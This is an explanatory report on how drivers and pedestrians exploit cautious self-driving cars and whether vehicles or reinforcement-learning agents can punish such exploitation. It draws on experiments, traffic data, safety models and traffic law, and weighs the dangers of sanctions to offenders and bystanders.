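People may also stop giving way to each other if a machine protects them from the consequences. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had 150 pairs of people drive small robotic cars over the internet. The two drivers in each pair drove towards each other on a single road for ten rounds. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the far end, and nothing if they took more than 30 seconds. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

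The researchers varied the cars' safety equipment. Automatic braking stopped the car once when it got close to an obstacle, and the driver then had to decide what to do. Automatic steering swerved the car off the road at the last moment. Both cars in a pair had the same equipment, and both drivers knew it. In half of the main experiment's pairs, drivers could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

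| Share of rounds | Manual driving | Automatic braking | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one driver gave way (no messages) | 34.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% |
| Drivers took turns giving way (no messages) | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Drivers took turns giving way (with messages) | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to work out who should go first, and they yielded significantly more often. Automatic steering removed the reason to yield. If neither driver swerved, both cars swerved by themselves, which delayed a driver no more than swerving deliberately. Whatever the other driver did, going straight was now at least as good as swerving, so the game had changed from chicken into something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Shirado and colleagues classed behaviour as purely self-interested in 13.6% of cases under manual driving and 79.3% under automatic steering, based on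 how far each driver stayed on the road when facing the other car.

For another 15 pairs, the researchers turned automatic steering off after the fifth round. Drivers did not start giving way significantly more often, even though they could now crash head-on. With so few pairs and only five rounds left, this shows that drivers can briefly keep the habit without automatic steering, but not that they would keep it for weeks on a real road.

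When messages were available, these drivers earned more with automatic steering despite losing reciprocity, averaging $0.654 a round compared with $0.558 under manual driving. Automatic steering also reduced collisions. Pairs with automatic steering earned more than even the manual pairs that took turns. But regardless of their earnings, drivers were more satisfied with their counterpart when that person gave way to them.

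Shirado's experiment involved no robotaxis, and both sides were equally protected from a crash. Still, it separates two reasons for exploiting a cautious car. Karpus's participants felt less guilt towards a machine, while protection from a crash was enough to stop most of Shirado's participants from giving way, even though they knew they were facing another person. A driver who meets a robotaxi that always yields has both reasons to exploit it.

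### Can caution make a road more dangerous?

If drivers learn to exploit cautious cars, the caution could cause some of the accidents it is meant to prevent. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models this possibility. Safe control is the branch of engineering that designs machines to stay within safety limits, and many of its methods prepare for the worst that a nearby human might do, so the autonomous car in the model always yields.

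The model's human drivers can be cautious or aggressive. Over many encounters, they shift towards whichever has worked better for them, and they ignore the small risk of a crash because they see crashes too rarely to estimate it. The paper assumes that being aggressive towards a cautious car always benefits a driver more than being cautious, and proves that the share of cautious human drivers then falls towards zero, so that eventually almost every encounter is between an aggressive human and a machine that yields.

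Whether this is more dangerous than mutual caution depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues simulate a road barely wide enough for two cars, with gravel on both sides. If both drivers are cautious, they slow down and pass each other on the paved part. If one is aggressive, that driver takes the middle at full speed and forces the other onto the gravel. Above a certain speed, a car on the gravel may crash, and the probability rises with speed. The researchers reproduce four types of interaction by changing the speeds and the size of random steering errors. The table gives their everyday example of each, with the simulated probability of a crash per encounter.

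| Type and example | Both cautious | Human aggressive, machine yields | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction with stop signs | 0.078% | 0.109% | +40% |
| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% | −9% |
| C: ordinary lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | +26% |
| D: high-speed lane change | 0.057% | 0.044% | −23% |

In types A and C, always yielding starts out safe but becomes more dangerous as drivers learn to exploit it. In types B and D, it remains the safest policy, because settling quickly who goes first is safer than having both cars hesitate. The two types of lane change also produce a higher combined payoff when one car presses on. So on a fast road, letting an aggressive driver in may be best for both the robotaxi and the driver, even if the driver always goes first.

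Zhang and colleagues propose that autonomous cars should sometimes be aggressive too. With their payoffs for type A, human drivers do better by being cautious once autonomous cars yield in fewer than about 74% of encounters. If the cars yield at about that rate and every human learns to be cautious, the average risk falls to about 0.086%, compared with 0.109% when the cars always yield.

The transition would be dangerous, however. If all human drivers were still aggressive when the cars adopted this policy, the average risk would first rise to about 0.119%. In encounters where both sides were aggressive, it would be 0.147%, nearly twice the risk when both sides are cautious. The policy could meet a limit on average risk while exceeding the same limit in individual encounters, which a safe punishment is not allowed to do.

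These results come from simulations of drivers with no courtesy or guilt. In Karpus's experiment with the game of chicken, more than half of the participants still cooperated with the AI agent, but they played only once and so had no chance to learn. People might cooperate less as they learn. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which software agents always cooperated with people, and most people eventually defected against them.

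### How often is a lane change a dilemma?

Drivers in real traffic might rarely gain by pushing in, even though a model can assume that they do. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, looked for social dilemmas in 7,636 lane changes recorded in several American cities by the sensors on cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. The recordings cover human drivers changing lanes in front of other humans or a Waymo, and Waymos changing lanes in front of humans.

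The researchers first used a clustering algorithm to sort the behaviour into two groups. Lane changers counted as cooperative if they moved across slowly and gently, and as defecting if they cut in sharply. Cars behind counted as cooperative if they made room. On average, cars that made room slowed by 5.0 metres per second, while those that did not sped up by 1.5.

The researchers next estimated the payoff of each choice, or how much it was worth to the driver. They assumed that drivers usually choose the option with the highest payoff but sometimes make mistakes, and that each payoff depends on 11 measurements taken just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps. They then used a computer to find the payoffs that best explained the drivers' choices. This gave values of T, R, S and P for both drivers in every lane change.

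By these estimates, about 4% of lane changes were social dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and 11% were for the driver behind. Most of these dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts. Only 4 of the 7,636 lane changes were games of chicken for the lane changer, and 54 were for the driver behind.

The method probably misses some conflicts of interest. It infers payoffs from what drivers did, so if people regularly make room out of courtesy, the estimates will treat making room as something that benefits them, and a dilemma that courtesy resolves may not look like one. The researchers' definition also requires mutual cooperation to have a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). That excludes some of the most familiar forms of Chicken, such as the one-lane bridge, where it is wasteful for both cars to wait. This may partly explain why Chicken is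 rare in these results.

Drivers showed little sign of exploiting Waymos in these counts, which are not adjusted for speed or traffic. Human drivers changing lanes were cooperative 61% of the time when a Waymo was behind them and 57% when a human driver was. Human drivers made room for 32% of Waymos changing lanes and 25% of humans. Waymos made room for only 33% of the humans who moved in front of them, compared with 26% for human drivers, so the data cannot show how people would treat a car that always made room.

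Chung and colleagues put more weight on their method than on their findings because the dataset has inaccuracies. The data also include only completed lane changes, so they would miss any cases in which a driver closed the gap and the Waymo gave up merging.

Some smaller studies that Chung and colleagues cite fit the exploitation argument better. In a field test with 18 participants, drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. In other field experiments, people drove differently behind an automated vehicle only when they could see that it was automated. But a driver who accepts a smaller gap may trust the automated vehicle to brake well without exploiting it.

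### Reports from city streets

News reports describe much clearer cases of people exploiting a car's caution. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), drawing on a New York Times story, describes people who block or taunt Waymos because the cars will not move when someone is too close. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car, and it drove off only when the man had stepped far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors.

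These people were not trying to save a few seconds, so the payoffs in the game of chicken describe them poorly. The incidents show that exploiting a machine can hurt its passengers. Karpus's experiments leave this out, and people might behave better if they thought about who was in the car. But a few incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is, or whether human taxi drivers face it less often.

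Robotaxis have also reportedly become more assertive. SFist describes Waymo's software as a bit more aggressive and human-like than when the cars first appeared in San Francisco, though still very cautious near crosswalks. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* mentions reports of aggressive driving and illegal manoeuvres, including U-turns. These impressions and individual incidents do not establish that assertive driving reduces exploitation.

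Driving more assertively within ordinary safety limits could, in principle, help a robotaxi a little. If it moves promptly into a safe gap, other drivers have less time to take the gap first. But if they know the robotaxi will still brake whenever a collision is possible, they can push in just as safely as before. Human drivers wait for one another because they can't be sure the other will brake, and assertive driving does not restore that doubt.

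It can also go wrong when the car misreads the situation. On 6 November 2026, police on a freeway near San Francisco were holding back traffic to clear debris when a Waymo edged towards an opening beside their patrol cars. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that officers drove into the gap and the Waymo went back into line. California regulators banned Waymos from the state's freeways that month, citing this and other incidents, and Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, blames the software's difficulty with unfamiliar situations, so the incident is not evidence about deliberately assertive driving. Hogan also doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, but regulators restricted the whole fleet without waiting for a collision.

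## Can a vehicle punish a bad driver without endangering anyone?

A car that gives way to avoid a collision can still delay the offender at their next meeting. Cooper and colleagues built this into the virtual car in their bridge experiment. They call the method a Stackelberg punishment, after a standard model in which a leader (here, the car) commits to a strategy and a follower (the human driver) picks the best reply to it.

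### Choosing how hard to punish

The designer first sets a cap, θ, on what the driver can earn while the punishment lasts. Among the strategies that keep the driver at or below the cap, the car then uses the one that is best for itself. If π is the car's strategy, M(π) is the driver's best reply, and V_car and V_driver are the two expected payoffs, the car chooses π to

maximise V_car(π, M(π)) subject to V_driver(π, M(π)) ≤ θ.

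With no cap, the result is the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. On the bridge, a car that maximized only its own payoff would bully the driver by always crossing first, whoever had right of way. The minmax punishment is to block the driver indefinitely, but then the car would never get across either. A lower cap makes the driver lose more, but the car still loses as little time as it can.

The cap on the driver's payoff, which Cooper and colleagues describe as a safe target level, does not by itself make the punishment safe, because it sets a maximum but no minimum. Suppose a car could wait on the bridge, which gives it 4 points and the driver 2, or barge past, which gives it 6 and the driver −5. With a cap of 2, the formula selects barging. This problem did not arise in the experiment, where every extra second of blocking also delayed the car. On a real road, the designer would have to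 remove dangerous manoeuvres from the car's options before applying the formula.

### Computing the punishment

To find the best strategy, Cooper and colleagues adapted an algorithm by Letchford and Conitzer for games in which players take turns and every sequence of moves forms a separate branch of a tree. The algorithm starts at the ends of the branches and works back towards the first move. At each point it lists the pairs of payoffs the car could bring about by committing to a strategy.

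In the small example below, the driver chooses whether to wait or push in, and the car then replies.

| Driver's move | Car's reply | Car's payoff | Driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Crosses quickly | 12 | 10 |
| Waits | Crosses slowly | 4 | 2 |
| Pushes in | Backs off | 10 | 12 |
| Pushes in | Stands its ground | 2 | 4 |

1. At the end of each branch, the algorithm records the two payoffs.
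2. Where the car moves, it keeps every outcome that the car could choose, including random mixtures. If the driver waits and the car tosses a coin between crossing quickly and slowly, the car averages 8 points and the driver 6. On a graph of the two payoffs, the mixtures form a straight line between the original outcomes.
3. Where the driver moves, it removes outcomes that the driver would refuse. The car can hold a driver who pushes in to 4 points by standing its ground, but no lower. A driver who expected less than 4 from waiting would therefore push in, so the algorithm cuts off the part of the "waits" line below 4.
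4. At the first move, it picks the remaining point that is best for the car and gives the driver no more than θ. Retracing the choices that led to this point gives the car's strategy.

With no cap, the car crosses quickly and earns 12, and its threat to stand its ground keeps the driver waiting. With a cap of 6, it tosses the coin and earns 8. With a cap of 4, it crosses slowly three times out of four and earns 6. No strategy can hold the driver's payoff below 4. Cooper and colleagues changed the original algorithm only by adding the cap in the last step.

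If the tree has m decision points and n end points, the running time is O(mn²), meaning it grows at most in proportion to m × n². Doubling both numbers can multiply the work by eight. In the simplified bridge game, each car had only four possible positions, giving 16 arrangements of the two cars, but ten moves each produced a tree of 2,621,437 points, of which 1,572,862 were end points. For a tree of that size, mn² is about 2.6 billion billion. The actual computation took far less work because no point in the tree needed more than 11 line segments.

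Real traffic is much harder to handle because it involves chance, simultaneous moves, and different sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. Any one of these features makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the game. A designer can remove the last feature by making a separate copy of a situation for each sequence that leads to it, but this copying turned 16 arrangements into millions of points. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm must become considerably more efficient before it can deal with finer movements.

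### What happened on the virtual bridge

The experiment took place online, with participants from the United States. Each played 20 rounds, using the arrow keys to move a car forward or backward. A round paid $0.13, less $0.01 for every two seconds the participant took to cross, so anyone who reached the 26-second limit earned nothing. Each participant started nearer the bridge in half of the rounds, which gave them right of way.

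For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car followed the right-of-way rule but always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it did the same until a participant bullied it. In the next round, the car took the bridge first and blocked it for 18 seconds, which capped the participant's pay at $0.02. If the participant then obeyed the rule, the car cooperated again in the following round, much as in tit-for-tat. The car also honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout the punishment round.

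About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Among those who bullied it at least once, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who had been punished. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016).

The punishment also seemed fair to most of the people who faced it. In a survey afterwards, 85% of the treated group and 91% of the control group called the car's driving fair, which was not a significant difference. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the treated group. Several control participants admitted taking advantage of the car because it always yielded.

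The punishment was also much larger than deterrence required. In the simplified game, going first was worth about 12 cents and going second about 10 cents, so bullying gained at most 2 cents. The punishment then cost 8 to 10 cents in the next round. A much shorter block would have cancelled the gain, and on a real bridge it would have exposed people to danger for less time. But participants had to notice the punishment and understand the reason for it, and a delay of a few seconds might have been too short for that.

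More than half of the participants who bullied the car once did so again despite the punishment. Cooper and colleagues expect that bullying would have died out over more rounds, but the experiment's 20 rounds were too few to test this. Part of the difference between the groups could also be because punished participants had little chance to bully the car during the round of punishment.

The design made deterrence easier than it would be on a road. Participants knew they would meet the same car again within a minute, the car always recognised them, and no other traffic was waiting. The treatment combined the horn with the block, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Survey comments suggest that the block mattered more. One participant wrote that one encounter with the slow car was enough to show that bullying was not worthwhile.

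Another weakness is that the payoffs counted only time, with no loss for a crash. The punishing car took the bridge first even when the human started nearer, so it broke the rule it was enforcing. On a real bridge, a driver with right of way might keep coming, and the car would then have to abandon the punishment or risk a collision.

### Who else would a sanction put at risk?

The table lists several ways a car on a real road could punish an offending driver and how each would affect that driver and other people.

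| Sanction | What the offender loses | Who else could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding the horn | A moment's comfort | Cyclists, horse riders and pedestrians who are startled or think the warning is for them |
| Refusing to yield next time, where the car has no duty to yield | A few seconds | Few people, provided that the car still brakes if the offender pushes in |
| Driving slowly in front | Seconds or minutes | Drivers queuing behind, and oncoming traffic if one of them overtakes |
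| Blocking the way | The length of the block | The car's own passengers, both queues, and anyone waiting for an ambulance |
| Braking hard | Composure, or the car | The people in both cars and in the vehicles behind |
| Reporting the driver | Whatever the police or another body decides | Anyone the car wrongly identifies |

Blocking the bridge delays many drivers besides the offender. Suppose the punisher blocks it for 18 seconds and a car arrives at each end every six seconds. On each side, one car arrives after six seconds and waits for 12, and another arrives after 12 seconds and waits for six. These four drivers lose a total of 36 seconds, twice as much as the offender, before counting the time the queues need to clear.

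The punisher's passengers also lose 18 seconds, and they sit in a stopped car in front of someone who is angry at the car. If that person retaliates, as some of Nikiforakis's participants did, the passengers could face an attack like the one on the San Francisco robotaxi.

Traffic law already forbids most of the stronger sanctions. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), which sets basic driving rules in most of Europe and many other countries, requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to obstruct traffic. It also bars drivers from braking abruptly without a safety reason or driving abnormally slowly without proper cause, and it reserves the horn mainly for warnings that might prevent an accident. The United States has not joined the convention, but the California Vehicle Code has similar rules. It prohibits blocking normal traffic by stopping or driving too slowly, unless safety,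 the law or (for slow driving) a steep hill requires it. Teaching another driver a lesson is not among these exceptions, and an 18-second block planned in advance would be very hard to defend under either the code or the convention.

The remaining options are to report the driver or to refuse courtesies. The effect of a report depends on the institution that receives it. A car has no duty to open a gap for a driver who wants to merge out of turn, so it can decline to do this for one who drove aggressively toward it yesterday. The refusal is safe only if the car keeps a steady speed rather than accelerating to close the gap. If the offender forces a way in anyway, the car has to brake and the offender loses nothing. A single car is also unlikely to meet the same offender often enough for the threat to matter, although a robotaxi company could share a list of number plates across its fleet.

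Bitar, Watling and Romano (2022), in *How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?*, dismiss Stackelberg punishment, along with sirens and threats of collision, as unlikely to work in the long term. They would prefer to subsidise automated vehicles and have them cooperate with each other by radio. But they do not test their claim about punishment, which could still work in their own example. There, a human driver gets a payoff of 0.35 by forcing an automated vehicle to yield and 0.10 by cooperating with it, so an expected loss of more than 0.25 would make cooperation the better choice. However, a driver may gain much more by forcing every automated vehicle on the way to work to yield than they lose when one occasionally refuses them a courtesy.

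### Would a formal safety rule forbid punitive braking?

Engineers have tried to write rules for careful driving that are precise enough for software to follow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed one well-known set, called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they argue that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS aims instead to ensure that a car never causes an accident.

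The model formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given you, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The right-of-way rule lets other drivers bully a compliant car, because the car has to wait whenever they refuse to give way.

The rule against hitting anyone from behind requires the rear car to keep a minimum distance. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, the distance is

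d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here a is the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds, b is the least that it will then brake, and B is the hardest that the front car is assumed to brake. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car covers before stopping in the worst case. The last term is the distance that the front car covers while braking as hard as B allows.

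Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The rear car must then stay at least about 40 metres behind. If the gap gets any shorter, the rear car has to start braking within half a second and keep braking until the distance is safe again.

The rule places no similar requirement on the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, likewise notes that only the following car reacts when both travel in the same direction, whereas cars driving towards each other share the responsibility. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, also requires the rear car to leave enough room to brake comfortably even if the car in front makes an emergency stop.

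A car could therefore punish a tailgater by braking as hard as B allows and still comply with the distance rule. Nobody gets hurt if the driver behind keeps a safe distance, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that no accident would happen if everyone followed the model's rules and its assumptions held. But a tailgater is by definition too close. A driver who follows 15 metres behind at 20 metres per second and takes a second to react covers 20 metres before starting to slow down, and so hits the car in front even if both cars have equally good brakes. Under RSS, the tailgater would be responsible, but the passengers in both cars could still be injured.

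The crash could also injure people who had complied with the rule. Suppose a third car is following the tailgater at the required distance. That distance allows for the tailgater braking as hard as B, but a car that hits another stops much more suddenly than brakes could stop it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car in front slows down faster than B, so the third car may crash even though its driver followed the rule.

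The distance rule alone does not exclude punitive braking, though the rest of the model points strongly against it. RSS is meant to make a car careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and a car that brakes in front of a tailgater for no reason risks an accident it could avoid. A designer could make this explicit by letting the car brake hard only for a hazard, much as the Vienna Convention does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn against requiring a front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, because the front car might also need to brake for a car ahead. A ban on needless braking avoids this conflict because it still lets the car brake for a hazard.

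### Small penalties for pedestrians

Pedestrians can exploit a cautious vehicle even more easily than drivers can. If it always stops for them, they can walk out in front of it whenever they like, and in a busy street it may never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models it with a game called sequential chicken.

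In this game, a vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. Each turn, they simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both want to arrive quickly, but both suffer a large loss if they reach the crossing point together. The model measures everything in seconds, so the loss from a collision is the delay a player would accept to avoid one.

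The researchers solve the game by working backwards. If the vehicle is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away, their choices lead to one of four positions: (y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1) or (y − 2, x − 2). The values of these four positions form the payoff table for the current turn, and the equilibrium of that table gives the value of the current position. When the two players are equally close, each yields with a probability that rises towards one half as they approach. Once only one has yielded, the other goes first and the conflict ends. But there is always some chance that neither will yield, and Fox and colleagues conclude that the best strategies must include a small probability of a collision when position is the only signal.

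A single-turn version shows why. Suppose a player who yields loses one second, and a collision is as bad as losing C seconds. If the other player refuses to yield with probability p, a player who goes ahead loses p × C seconds on average. A player has a reason to yield only if that loss is at least one second, so p must be at least 1/C. In equilibrium, each player refuses with probability 1/C, and they collide with probability 1/C². If C is a million, each refuses once in a million encounters and they collide once in a trillion.

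Programming a vehicle to hit people on purpose, however rarely, is clearly unacceptable. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, note that the law might treat a resulting death as murder, because the programmers would have planned it. They propose replacing the rare collision with a much milder, non-lethal penalty that is used more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water, or driving close enough to make an assertive pedestrian uncomfortable. In the single-turn version of their game, a penalty as bad as losing three seconds would require each side to refuse to yield a third of the time, and the pedestrian would suffer the penalty in one encounter out of nine.

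To test whether people respond to such small threats, Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of the model with a physical self-driving vehicle, a small one that carries a single passenger. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the 27 participants had to take small steps to keep them slow too. Each participant crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. A person on board could stop the vehicle at any moment, and if they did, the participant counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

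Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, and the model matched this pattern well between four metres and one metre. The model fit best when a collision counted as a loss of only three seconds, whereas the vehicle used a value of 100 seconds when deciding whether to yield. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle too close, which would support using small penalties. But participants knew that the vehicle was very slow and that somebody would stop it. The operator on board stopped it three times, and each participant involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

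Earlier results also suggest that the setting matters. Camara and Fox found that pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory would again accept a delay of about three seconds to avoid a collision. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, participants would accept almost any delay to avoid it. We can't tell from these estimates how strongly people would react to a wet sleeve.

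Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts that Soni and Fox recorded, and the vehicle in 43%. These figures do not show how often a vehicle would get through a real crowd, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian went first and further away after the vehicle did. The experiment also had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields, so it cannot show that the threat made anyone more willing to wait.

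Entering someone's personal space can be dangerous. Camara and Fox divide the space in front of a moving vehicle into three zones. In the farthest zone, the pedestrian can still get out of the way. In the nearest, neither side can prevent a collision. In the middle one, which they call the trust zone, the vehicle can still stop in time but the pedestrian can no longer escape. The trust zone begins when the vehicle is closer than v t_p + w v/u, where v is its speed, t_p is the pedestrian's reaction time, w is the vehicle's width and u is the pedestrian's speed. It ends at the stopping distance, v t_v + v²/(2μg), where t_v is the vehicle's reaction time, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

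For a vehicle 1.8 metres wide travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the trust zone stretches from about 11 metres away to about 4. This assumes the pedestrian takes a second to react and walks at 1.4 metres per second. A vehicle that drives into this zone to make someone uncomfortable relies entirely on its own sensors and brakes. The penalty injures nobody as long as they work, but every use carries a small risk that they fail.

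There is little public support for taking that risk. *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, describes responses to a British consultation on whether automated vehicles should ever edge through a crowd. Most respondents thought it was never acceptable if it created any chance of injury, although a few argued that vehicles would struggle to make progress without a small but credible threat. IAM RoadSmart worried that a vehicle might fail to detect someone in the crowd. In answers published by the Scottish Law Commission on whether developers should disclose their ethics policies, the Association of British Insurers and the research body Thatcham Research said that automated vehicles should always try to stay out of any crash zone.

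Fox himself told the same consultation about a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand that was interested in making its vehicles behave the same way. If assertiveness sells cars, manufacturers have a reason to set the penalties higher than deterrence requires.

Camara and Fox also recognise that engineers have almost no precedent for building a civilian system that deliberately harms members of the public, even slightly. They compare such a system to Facebook's experiment of showing some users sad news, which drew criticism in 2014. A vehicle would also have to distinguish a pedestrian who is pushing in from one who has not seen it. A blind person or a small child who steps into the road cannot respond to the threat, so spraying them would be a false sanction that deters nobody.

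## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning come to cooperate through punishment?

Cooper and colleagues decided in advance how their car would punish. An agent could also learn how to punish through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. In the experiments below, several agents learn at once by playing a social dilemma thousands of times. Each tries to raise its own reward, and some of its actions reduce another agent's reward. Researchers then see whether the agents start to punish defectors and whether they start to cooperate.

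Many of these agents use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, γ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's estimate for the best action in the new situation, s′. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 3, the reward is 5, the best next estimate is 2, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8, so the old estimate moves a fifth of the way there, from 3 to 3.76. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by acting at random, often at first and less later.

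An agent like this cannot be deterred by a threat it has never experienced. It also does not take into account that its own behaviour changes what others learn. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien therefore think strategies such as tit-for-tat are unlikely to emerge from this kind of learning without help.

### The test environments

The simplest environments are the games from the first section, played repeatedly. In others, agents move around a grid, as in a small video game. In an early one by Perolat and colleagues, agents gather apples from a shared supply and can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The table lists the environments used in the main experiments below.

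| Environment | The dilemma | The sanction | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defecting always earns more in a single round | A deduction from the target's reward | Share of cooperative moves, total reward |
| Public goods game | Each agent gains by contributing nothing | A fine paid to the punisher | Share of contributors, total reward |
| Clean Up | Apples grow only if agents stop eating and clean one of two kinds of pollution | A beam that freezes the target | Total reward, how far the agents concentrate on one kind |
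| Allelopathic Harvest | Berries grow faster if most are the same colour, but planting takes time away from eating | The same beam | Total reward, share of the commonest colour |

### Policies that switch to punishment

In a grid world or on a road, no single action is labelled "defect", so an agent that punishes defection needs a way to recognise it. In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed this by training one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to cooperate and another to punish. The agent follows the cooperative policy until it sees its partner depart from that policy, then switches to the punishing one, and later returns to cooperation. They showed, in theory and in simulated games, that such agents can maintain cooperation.

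The same researchers also proposed a version for agents that cannot see what their partner does. The agent starts punishing when its average reward falls below what mutual cooperation should bring, minus a margin for bad luck. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, with a margin of 0.5, punishment would start when the average fell below 2.5 points. A partner that defected in one round out of four would lower the average to 2.25 and be punished, while one that defected in one round out of ten would lower it only to 2.7 and go unpunished. With a smaller margin, the agent would punish more defectors, but also more partners for losses they did not cause, such as a delay due to roadworks.

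In these designs the agents learn how to cooperate and how to punish, but the programmer decides that they will punish defection. It is harder to tell whether agents would learn to punish defection on their own.

### Fines that go to the punisher

Schmid and colleagues added punishment to the agents' list of moves. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect and, at the same time, which of its partner's moves to fine, if any. One possible choice is "cooperate, and fine defection". The fine passes from the partner to the agent only if the partner makes the move that the agent chose to fine.

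Agents earned 1 point each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 1.5. Without fines, some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection. With a fine of 2 points, agents consistently cooperated after about 500 rounds. The researchers then tried a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 agents, pairing them at random each round so that partners could fine each other. Over 90% of agents came to contribute when fines were available, but contributions were low and unstable without them.

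Letting the punisher keep the fine removes the problem of second-order free-riding, because agents have no reason to leave punishment to others. In a group of 16, agents that could impose fines ended up earning more than those that could not, however many of each there were. But keeping the fine also makes it profitable to punish cooperators.

By the end of training in the 64-agent game, about 50 agents contributed and fined defectors, about 10 contributed and fined other contributors, and four contributed nothing and fined contributors. With this mix, a contributor pays a fine in about 22% of rounds and a defector in about 79%, so contributing is still the better choice. But an agent that fines contributors collects in about 94% of rounds, while one that fines defectors collects in only about 6%. An agent that cared only about its own reward should therefore start fining contributors. If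 enough agents did so, contributing would no longer be the better choice.

Schmid and colleagues' two-player prisoner's dilemma with fines offers a possible reason why most agents did not discover this. They found no stable equilibrium in that game, and suggest that learning may have settled on cooperation because the agents gradually stopped exploring. If the same is true of the larger game, the 90% figure depends on when the agents stopped exploring, and agents that kept learning might not keep cooperating.

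### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn whom to punish by watching each other. Whenever one agent could punish another, a public record shared by all the agents stores what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished, and a decision not to punish counts as approval.

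Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent is looking at. An agent that punishes receives a small bonus if its classifier predicts that the group would do the same, and loses twice as much if the classifier predicts otherwise. The designers add this bonus to give agents a motive to punish, much as their own dislike of free-riders motivated Fehr and Gächter's participants. The agents never have to reveal their rewards or their policies, which would suit competing car companies.

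The researchers tested the agents in Clean Up and in Allelopathic Harvest. In Allelopathic Harvest, half of the 16 agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, the other half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue. An agent can punish another by zapping it with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and usually turn grey when they eat, so others can recognise free-riders by their colour.

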